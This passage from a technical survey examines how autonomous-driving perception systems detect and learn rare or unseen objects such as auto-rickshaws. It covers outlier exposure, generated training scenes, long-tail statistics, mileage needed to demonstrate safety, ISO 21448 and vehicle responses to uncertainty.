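The model is most confident in its wrong answer for the third taxi, so that taxi ranks below many ordinary cars that are partly hidden or far away. Training on labels for the first two taxis may be enough to correct the third. But if the model confidently classifies every auto-rickshaw as a car, none will reach an annotator, however many rounds the engineers run. A taxi that the detector misses won't reach an annotator either, because it has no box to rank.

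Ranking by disagreement instead of entropy keeps annotators from wasting time on objects that are merely hard to see, such as the two lights on a dark road. But it still misses unseen objects when the model's predictions agree about them. In the bird's-eye-view tests by Yu and colleagues, dropout runs agreed more about unseen motorcycles than about known parts of the scene, so ranking those scenes by disagreement would have picked the motorcycles less often than choosing at random.

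Random sampling can select any logged object, but it finds rare ones slowly. If one logged object in 10,000 is an auto-rickshaw, a random sample of 1,000 objects has about a 10% chance of including one. Engineers can search more efficiently with signals that don't depend on the classifier's confidence. They could look for places where lidar detects something solid but the detector drew no box, or where a larger model that is too slow to run in the car gives a different label.

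A company can also choose training cases by how well the car drove. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company does this for its robotaxis. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips. Waymo generates examples of better driving for those events, retrains the driving software on them and tests it in simulation. The company releases the new version only once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

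This approach can catch a confident mislabel, but only if the error makes the car drive badly. If the car follows a taxi labelled "car" without any trouble, the Critic has nothing to flag. That may be a sensible use of limited effort, since harmless errors matter less, but the gap in the training data can stay hidden until a taxi does something an ordinary car wouldn't.

### Generated rare scenes

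When driving logs contain too few examples of rare objects, engineers can generate more. *M4World* uses a video model that produces camera images and lidar scans of a street from a description of what should be in it and where. At first the generator had the same problem as the detector, because training on ordinary driving didn't reliably teach it to draw rare objects.

They therefore adapted it to each rare case with the few clips they had. Half the clips in this extra training showed the rare object, and the rest showed ordinary driving. They froze the main network and trained only a small add-on, because retraining the whole network on so few clips can make its output less varied and harder to control. The adapted generator could then place the tree-hauling truck in different scenes and weather.

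*One Image is All You Need* (2026) describes a way to generate training images from a single reference picture. It reports that detectors trained only on the generated images remained competitive with detectors trained on real ones. Its tests included road works.

Studies have often overstated how useful generated data is. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that earlier studies had usually trained a detector on generated images and then on real ones, for twice as many total epochs (passes through the training data) as the real-only detector they compared it with. When Zeng and colleagues trained the real-only detector for the same number of epochs, the advantage from generated data disappeared.

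Their own method inserts 3D models of objects into real street videos. They added 420 edited samples to the 28,130 real ones in nuScenes.

| Training | Real data only | Earlier generators | Real data and 420 edited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal number of epochs | 34.5% | not compared | 36.1% |
| Twice as many | 38.4% | 35.4–38.1% | 38.7% |

With longer training, the edited samples added only 0.3 points of mean average precision, while training for longer on the real data alone had added 3.9. These averages cover common classes, though, so they are a poor measure of performance on rare objects. In *M4World*, the average also barely changed, but recall for the tree-hauling truck rose by almost 69 points. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), which uses generation models from NVIDIA, also reports its largest gains in difficult scenarios.

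In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether better detection leads to better driving. They used a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Their method takes video from a single front camera, such as a dashcam, and generates the side and rear views that a self-driving car would have recorded. This lets them train on rare events that other people happened to film.

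Researchers fine-tuned the driving model Alpamayo R1 and tested it on several kinds of rare event. In scenes with uncommon vehicles, the original model collided half the time and scored 0.575. The fine-tuned versions had no collisions there and scored between 0.717 and 0.765. Versions trained on generated views did about as well as versions trained on real ones.

The rare events may account for only part of the improvement, because the fine-tuning also included 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories. The overall collision rates differ by multiples of about 5.6 percentage points, which suggests that there were only about 18 test scenes. A model that avoids collisions in the few scenes with uncommon vehicles could still hit other uncommon vehicles.

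Waymo has the most ambitious generator of this kind that a robotaxi company has described. It announced the Waymo World Model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). According to Waymo (2026), the model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

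Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's actions, the layout of the road and traffic, or a written description. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo says the model lets it explore situations its fleet has never met, but the fleet therefore has no recordings of those situations to check the simulation against. The simulated lidar scan of an elephant is extrapolated from ordinary video and from scans of other things, and the announcement gives no measure of its accuracy.

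The announcement also reports no measured safety gain from the model. In 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that claim covers the whole service and predates the announcement. Waymo also said that year that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when driving themselves.

The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generated scenes can be physically implausible and that better performance on them may not reduce risk on real roads. It reports that the field still lacks standard ways to measure how such data affects safety.

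Someone also has to think of an object, such as an elephant, before a generator can draw it. Generated scenes can therefore fill a gap that someone has noticed or guessed at much more easily than one nobody has thought of.

### A class for everything else

An "other" class is meant to cover kinds of objects that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and trained a third "other" output on cups and skyscrapers, then tested the network on the remaining classes.

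The "other" output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice. The network had learned to separate cups and skyscrapers from keyboards and porcupines, and small furry animals fall on the same side of that boundary as porcupines.

A real system would have more than two kinds of object in its "other" class, so it would do better than this. But it could still classify an auto-rickshaw as a car if the auto-rickshaw shares more features with cars than with anything in the "other" class.

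Li and colleagues call adding an extra class the most natural solution if its examples share some structure and represent what will appear later. They give autonomous driving as an example where this is unrealistic, because the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also uses a collection of strange objects but doesn't add an output. The model keeps its list of classes and learns to spread its probability evenly when it is shown an outlier. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

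$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]}_{\text{known objects}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln p_c(x')\Big]}_{\text{outliers}}$$

The first part is ordinary training. $D_{\text{in}}$ is the set of known objects, *x* is a picture from it, and *y* is the correct label. A picture of a car adds 0.02 to the loss if the model gives "car" a probability of 98%, and 0.92 if it gives 40%, so the model learns to give the correct label a high probability.

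In the second part, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers and *K* is the number of classes. With three classes, an outlier given class probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% adds 3.08 before weighting, while one given a third for each class adds 1.10, the lowest possible value. The weight α sets how much the outliers count, and Li and colleagues used 0.5.

The method makes the model report high uncertainty, but this isn't epistemic uncertainty as the entropy formula measures it. If every member of an ensemble has learned to give each of three classes a probability of one third for an outlier, the members all agree, so a detector that uses only disagreement would make no use of what they learned from the outliers.

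*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that the cues a model learns from one set of outliers also help it detect kinds it hasn't trained on. Li and colleagues found this partly true when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet photographs as outliers, and tested it on six collections of unseen images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of them, including street-view house numbers and textures. It didn't help with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the outlier photographs.

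Outlier exposure did more harm on familiar objects. Li and colleagues tested the network on known classes from other image collections and on known pictures with added fog, snow, blur and similar damage. Outlier exposure lowered its accuracy on these by over 10%, and also lowered its accuracy on ordinary known pictures. A model trained to give low confidence on a large and varied set of pictures may well give low confidence on a truck in fog too.

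### Outliers pasted into street scenes

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that retraining the network that labels the street can make it worse at that task. They left the network unchanged and used outliers to train a small separate detector on its features, so the labels of known objects stay exactly as they were.

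The features come from DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. It represents each 14-by-14-pixel patch with 1,024 numbers. To make outliers, Hölle and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and places. They then trained the small detector to tell patches of pasted objects from patches of ordinary street.

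Its score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a patch's features *x* are among outliers and among known objects:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)}$$

The two sides are equal if outliers and known objects are equally common in training. The detector can therefore estimate the ratio without working out how common each feature is in either group.

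The theory section's example used two bell curves, with known objects centred on 0 and unseen ones on 2. Rarity among known objects couldn't separate −2 from +2, but the ratio of the unseen density to the known density can, because it is 7.4 at +2 and 0.0025 at −2. If the pasted outliers instead follow a curve centred on −2, while real unseen objects are still centred on 2, the detector learns a ratio of 0.0025 for a typical unseen object and scores it as very familiar.

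Hölle and colleagues allow for outliers that are imperfect in this way. Their detector works like the evidential networks in the bird's-eye-view tests and calculates its uncertainty in the same way. It estimates an amount of evidence that the patch is known, $e_{\text{in}}$, and an amount that it is an outlier, $e_{\text{out}}$, and combines them into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e_{\text{out}}+1}{e_{\text{in}}+1} $$

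| Patch (invented figures) | Evidence for known | Evidence for outlier | Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Similar to a pasted object | 1 | 19 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Unlike anything in training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A standard classifier can be very confident about the last patch without any basis. Here, the score stays near 1 because there is no evidence either way. This prevents false alarms on rare known things such as bicycles, but a completely new object doesn't get an especially high score either. Its score would exceed a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 2.

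The table compares this detector with a standard classifier trained on the same features and the same pasted objects. FPR@95 again counts the known pixels wrongly flagged.

| Test set | Average precision, standard | Average precision, with evidence | FPR@95, standard | FPR@95, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6% | 94.2% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
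| Lost and Found, without known classes | 73.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Road Anomaly | 91.3% | 93.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9% | 95.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | 87.4% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

These are very large gains over the methods without outliers, such as softmax confidence, which has an average precision of 28% on RoadAnomaly21. Most of the improvement comes from the pretrained features and the pasted objects rather than the treatment of uncertainty, since the standard classifier in the table already reaches 92.6%. The comparison can't show how much the features and the objects each contribute.

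Hölle and colleagues describe their average FPR@95 of 2.5% across five test sets as the lowest among leading methods, but most of the other methods lack results on some of those sets. UNO, which used additional street scenes and more varied outliers, has results on four. On those four, the listed figures average 2.4% for UNO and 2.8% for Hölle and colleagues.

The results answer part of Li and colleagues' objection. Freezing the main network preserves accuracy on known objects, and the detector also works on things it didn't train on. Allowing for imperfect outliers helped most on the Lost and Found obstacles, which include boxes and pallets that differ a lot from the pasted objects. But COCO contains cows, sofas and boats, which Fishyscapes also pastes into its scenes, so some of the "unseen" kinds were in the outlier data.

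When the detector marks an unknown object, it tends to leave out tyres and parts of trailers, because these also appear on known vehicles. For auto-rickshaws, this error is more worrying than the detector's average results, because they consist largely of such familiar parts.

### Pretraining and models that know the name

Broad pretraining means training a network on a large, varied collection of images before it learns the driving task. A network trained on millions of varied pictures has probably learned many more distinctions than one trained only to tell cars from motorcycles.

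Li and colleagues measured how much this helps, using thresholds that let 95% of known images pass. With ResNet-50, an ordinary network trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, softmax confidence accepted 77% of the images in ImageNet-OOD as known. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest pretrained network they tested, softmax confidence accepted 56% and the maximum logit accepted 45%. This is an improvement, but a detector that misses almost half of the unseen images is still unreliable.

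Even though the linear oracle learned from labelled unseen images, it fell more than 5% short of perfect separation with this network's features. The best practical method did clearly worse. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, although a curved boundary might reduce it somewhat.

Vision-language models connect pictures with words. One common design trains an image network and a text network on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. An open-vocabulary detector uses this to replace the fixed class list with written names. It compares each object with every name and chooses the closest, so engineers can add a class by typing its name, without collecting or labelling new data.

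Suppose the taxi's similarity is 0.24 to "car", 0.20 to "truck" and 0.22 to "motorcycle". If the model multiplies these by 100 before the softmax, as one well-known design does, it gives "car" a probability of 87%. Adding the name "auto-rickshaw", with a similarity of 0.30, changes the top result to "auto-rickshaw", at over 99%, without changing any of the network's weights.

Such a model has probably seen the taxi in pretraining, even though it is missing from the driving data, because captioned photographs of auto-rickshaws are common on the web. This exposure helps the car recognize the taxi, but it makes the model a poor test of whether uncertainty rises on something new. It is also hard to establish what the model has never seen, because that would require searching the entire pretraining collection.

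The list of names is still closed, however long it is, so if "auto-rickshaw" is missing, the softmax in the example still gives 87% to "car". A model that writes free text instead of choosing from a list avoids this problem, but the planner then needs a way to turn that text into a speed and a path.

Waymo uses a vision-language model in roughly this role, to help with rare and novel situations. It trained the model using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The other sensors would detect free space, but the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo gives no figures for how often the model recognises such situations.

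Recognising an object in a good photograph is also easier than recognising it in traffic. *M4World* used a vision-language model to judge its videos, and first tested the model on real ones. The test used only objects at least 100 pixels across on the shorter side, which would exclude an auto-rickshaw far down the road. When asked whether each cropped object belonged to its labelled category, the model agreed for 95% of the crops. Another program had supplied the labels, so when the two disagreed, either the model or the label could be wrong.

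Waymo's largest models are too big to make decisions on board in real time, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation. Waymo reports that the small models retain the large ones' superior performance. But the small models could perform well on average and still handle rare objects worse than the large ones do, since those objects seldom appear in the small models' training examples.

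## Statistics of rare objects

Even if a company finds every unfamiliar kind of object in its driving logs and trains its classifier on each one, its cars will still meet kinds that never appeared in the logs. Nobody can list those kinds, but the logs contain enough information to estimate how often the cars will meet them.

### The chance that the next object is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If *N* is the number of objects seen so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

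$$P(\text{next object is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a million logged objects include 200 kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next object is of a new kind is one in 5,000. A car that passes 100 objects a mile would meet a new kind about every 50 miles.

This estimate works because the next object on the road is in nearly the same position as an object removed at random from the million. Exactly 200 of the million have no other object of their kind in the logs, so the removed object has a 200-in-a-million chance of belonging to a kind that the remaining objects don't include. Training on those 200 kinds doesn't lower the estimate, because the estimate concerns kinds that aren't in the logs at all.

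The estimate requires counting each encounter once, however many frames it fills. It also assumes that the next drive will resemble the logged ones, so an estimate from Phoenix is of little use in Delhi. People have to sort the objects into kinds, or at least check the sorting, because a classifier that labels every street sweeper "truck" will never count street sweepers as a new kind. They also have to decide how finely to divide the kinds, and finer divisions produce more kinds seen only once. Finally, the formula does not account for danger, so a new design of litter bin on the pavement counts as much as a mattress in the lane.

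### Short and long tails

The estimate gives the current chance of a surprise. The rate at which that chance falls as the company adds cases depends on the shape of the long tail, which consists of the many kinds of object that are each very rare but are not rare as a group.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. In a short-tail world there are 1,000 unseen kinds, and a fleet meets each one once per million miles on average. In a long-tail world there are 100,000 kinds, and it meets each one once per 100 million miles. Both fleets start with one surprise per 1,000 miles. Assume that engineers fix every kind permanently after the first encounter. If a fleet meets a given kind every *L* miles on average, the chance that it still hasn't met that kind after *m* miles is

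$$e^{-m/L}$$

and this is also the expected share of surprises that remain.

| Miles driven | Surprises left, short tail | Surprises left, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100 million | Practically none | 37% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 0.005% |

After 10 million miles, the short-tail fleet meets a surprise about every 22 million miles, while the long-tail fleet still meets one every 1,105 miles. By then, the long-tail engineers have fixed about 9,500 kinds of surprise, nearly ten times as many as the short-tail engineers, but each fix prevents a surprise that occurs only once per 100 million miles.

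A company can tell fairly early whether it faces a short or a long tail by counting repeats. After a million miles, the short-tail fleet should have encountered about 368 kinds of object once and 184 kinds twice, while the long-tail fleet should have encountered about 990 kinds once and only 5 twice. If the unusual objects in a company's logs almost never recur, fixing them one at a time will achieve little. Real roads presumably contain kinds of every rarity, so progress would be quick while engineers fix the more common ones and slow down afterwards.

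In his 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, made this argument with larger numbers. He compared 100 kinds of unsafe surprise, each met once per 100 million miles, with 100,000 kinds, each met once per 100 billion miles. In both cases, a car meets an average of one unsafe surprise per million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but only about 1% of the 100,000 kinds. Fixing that 1% would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail testing ceiling. The talk contains no measurements of the tail, and its slide on the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution".

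His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives a reason to expect a long tail. Many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person, a sign and a pole, but the car should stop and then drive on at the fixed sign, and stay stopped for the worker. Fifty ordinary features can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most combinations need no special response, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

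Koopman asks whether companies can catch enough cases, rather than all of them, for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and claims that iterative improvement can't handle long tails. That is too strong as a general rule, because even the long tail in the table runs out after a billion miles, but it fits a fleet that can't drive far enough to reach that point.

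### Learning from very few examples

The illustration assumes that one encounter is enough to fix a kind. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that learning from rare events is itself the main difficulty, whatever the shape of the tail. (The two worlds suggest that the shape matters too, since surprises start out equally rare in both.)

Training estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust a network's weights, from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng consider the case where ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average but still add random noise. They prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/*p* times what it would be without that noise, where *p* is the probability of the rare event. For an event that occurs in one example per million, the variance is at least a million times greater.

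The proof assumes that rare and ordinary examples produce gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng consider this plausible at the start of training. Later, once the network recognises cars, more pictures of cars produce only small gradients, so the penalty should shrink.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, construct a case where it doesn't. In their model, 90% of the training examples show one common situation with two correct answers, and each example records only one of them, chosen at random. These examples keep pushing the weights in random directions even after the network has learned that both answers are acceptable. After *T* examples, the useful signal about a rare kind with probability *p* has grown in proportion to *pT*, and the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{T/d}$, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds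 the noise only when

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

The rarer a kind of object is, the more examples of it the network needs. With 1,000 dimensions, a kind that appears once per 100,000 examples requires about 10 million examples in total, including 100 of that kind. A kind ten times rarer requires a billion, including 1,000 of that kind.

A long tail greatly increases the data needed to reduce encounters with unseen kinds of object. Suppose the probability of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. The table shows how much the data must grow to cut the remaining encounters with unseen kinds to a tenth.

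| Tail | If one encounter fixes a kind | In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The model fits driving decisions better than object labels, because waiting and overtaking are often both correct, while a clearly visible car has only one correct label. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also write for Mobileye, which sells driving systems and promotes its own method of avoiding the problem.

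Both calculations assume that training examples appear at their natural frequency, but engineers can change that frequency. In the *M4World* experiment, tree-hauling trucks went from almost absent to 1% of the training clips, and the detector learned to find most of them. Liu and Feng recommend training on rare events alone where possible, but warn that these events are hard to identify. They also warn that standard corrections for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while ratios in driving often exceed a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

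### Shared features and plain obstacles

Different kinds of object share features, although the heavy-tail argument treats each kind as a separate problem. Suppose that the 100,000 kinds in the long-tail world fall into families of 100, and that learning any one member is enough to learn the whole family. The fleet then has 1,000 families to learn and meets each one once per million miles, as in the short-tail world. With families of ten, 37% of the surprises would remain after 10 million miles, compared with 90% if the fleet had to learn every kind separately.

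Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far learning spreads from one kind to another. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepted that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but not that it will be enough. Liu and Feng propose better generalisation as one remedy and point out that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. The training experiments in the previous section support a middle position, because pasted outliers helped detectors find other strange objects, but mostly when those objects shared features with the pasted ones.

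Another reply is that a car often doesn't need to identify an object to avoid it. Lidar can measure an object's shape and position regardless of how the system labels it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that checks every proposed path for collision risk and for compliance with physical limits and traffic laws.

Such protection reduces the number of dangerous surprises without changing the shape of the tail. A car that can safely avoid nine out of ten unseen kinds of object starts with one dangerous surprise per 10,000 miles in both worlds, instead of one per 1,000. The long-tail fleet still has 90% of these surprises left after 10 million miles.

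Some of the remaining cases are hard because the measured shape is misleading. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle. The gap between them looked clear, but the dog was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. He slowed down because the scene looked odd. An auto-rickshaw is hard for a different reason, because the planner can't predict where it will go next from its exact position alone.

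Koopman describes the industry's current approach as a hybrid, in which the software does most of the driving and requests help from a remote human with the rest. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. He considers that problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

### Miles needed for proof

A company could measure how often its cars crash instead of counting kinds of objects. The crash rate includes the effect of any unseen objects the cars meet, in proportion to how often they meet them. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of driving this would take.

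American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a self-driving car has a death rate *F* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than the human one, testers need enough miles for this chance to fall to 5% at the human rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

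That is the minimum, and it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, and how many it would take to have an 80% chance of showing that a car is safer than human drivers if it really is 20% safer.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
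| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the shorter distance in six weeks. The strongest evidence therefore arrives only after many cars are already on the road.

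Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the minimum for the test on deaths. These miles don't satisfy the test, though, because they included a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the minimum rises to about 435 million miles.

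Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, it would need another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion miles, although a growing fleet would get there sooner. A large safety advantage would also take fewer miles to prove than a small one. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, though this figure is rough because only about six deaths would be expected over that distance.

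Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles for their injury crash rate to be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures put injury crashes 82% below its benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of street. Clubic also describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

This is good evidence that unseen objects don't cause injuries often enough to cancel the cars' other advantages in the cities where they drive. It is weaker evidence about the rarest objects. If a fleet meets a certain kind of object once per 100 million miles on average, there is a 7% chance that it hasn't met one in 271 million miles. For a kind met once per billion miles, the chance is 76%. The mileage also comes from five metropolitan areas and a series of software versions, so the evidence doesn't necessarily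 apply to a new city or the latest release.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Engineers who have to approve a car before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles need another way to argue that it is safe. ISO 21448, an international standard, provides one for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design is inadequate for the situation, such as a classifier with no class for auto-rickshaws. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers broken sensors and similar faults.

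The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car labels a taxi "car" and follows it safely | Testers find that the car misjudges taxis turning across its lane |
| Unknown | The car would handle a strange trailer well, but nobody has tried it | The car would hit the trailer, and nobody has tried it |

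Developers must reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Once testers find the turning taxi, engineers can improve the software or restrict where the car drives, and then test again. To find the unknown hazards, they must search for scenarios that nobody has listed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this attention to unknown scenarios as the standard's original contribution, because it explicitly allows for situations that the training data don't cover.

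*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a process in which developers first specify the system and its intended operating conditions, then identify hazards and their possible causes, test the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any point, they change the design and repeat the tests. Otherwise, they evaluate the remaining risk, release the system, and monitor it in operation for new problems.

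According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Counting scenarios isn't enough, because a few likely and deadly ones can matter more than thousands of harmless ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the SOTIF standard gives no required number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

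The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of scenario seen exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. If testers drive 10 million miles and find five hazardous kinds exactly once each, they should expect a new hazardous kind about once every 2 million miles. Five cases are too few for a precise rate, and testers would still have to estimate how much harm each encounter is likely to cause.

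A long tail can make this evidence too expensive to collect. If the target were one surprise per 100 million miles, the short-tail fleet in the earlier illustration would reach it after 11.5 million miles of driving and fixing, and the long-tail fleet after 1.15 billion. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazards may be economically infeasible even when all the evidence about known ones looks good. It therefore treats monitoring after release as essential.

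## Tests of vehicles that act on uncertainty

A warning that an object is unfamiliar prevents a crash only if the car can respond usefully in time. It can slow down, keep more distance, stop, ask a person for help, or pass the case to a slower, stronger model. Two recent studies tested such responses, one on a racing car and the other in a simulator.

### What a car can do with a warning

Slowing down needs the least information. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 m/s but only 12 metres from 12 m/s. A false alarm does little harm if the car slows gently. The warning has to come early, though, and the uncertainty score has to react to a single object.

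Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) proposed several uncertainty thresholds in *Defensive Perception*. Crossing the first notifies the system, and crossing higher ones slows the vehicle or puts it into a safe state. They averaged the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout over the whole image and tested this measure on recorded scenes at night, at dawn, and in rain and snow. The average suits changes that affect most of the image, but if an auto-rickshaw covers 0.1% of the pixels, raising their uncertainty from 0 to 1 raises the average by only 0.001.

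To keep more distance from an object, a vehicle must estimate the object's position and how wrong that estimate may be. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) enlarges each obstacle by a margin that covers its position error with a chosen probability. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each horizontal direction, a 95% margin is 0.67 metres. On KITTI's real street scenes, the paper's detector produced less accurate boxes where it reported more uncertainty, but the correlation was only 0.41. The method also can't add a margin around an object that the detector misses.

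A car needs enough distance to stop and a safe place to do it, because stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers a request for help.

A remote operator can recognise things that the software can't, but this helps only when the car can wait. In a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds", and that the requests aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance. In three seconds, a car at 15 m/s travels 45 metres. Waymo's cars keep driving in the meantime and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, covers seven companies, whose average one-way connection delays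 ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Those delays are short compared with the time a person needs to look at the scene and answer. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help.

The person who answers a car's query can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped and sent a query to check whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

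A larger model can answer faster than a person, but its answer must arrive before the car reaches the object. A car 30 metres away reaches the object in five seconds at 6 m/s and in two seconds at 15 m/s. The larger model must also provide information about the object that the onboard model can't.

### A racing car with a random-set network

A softmax classifier has to divide all its probability among single classes. The method in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) can also assign some of it to a set of classes, such as "car or motorcycle", without choosing between them. The amount assigned to exactly one set *B* is its mass, *m*(*B*). The belief in a set *A* adds up the masses of *A* and of every smaller set inside it:

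$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B)$$

Suppose the network outputs a belief of 0.2 in "car", 0.1 in "motorcycle" and 1 in "car or motorcycle" for the auto-rickshaw. The mass on the pair is then 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides each set's mass equally among its members, which gives 55% for car and 45% for motorcycle. It uses the entropy of these probabilities as the uncertainty score.

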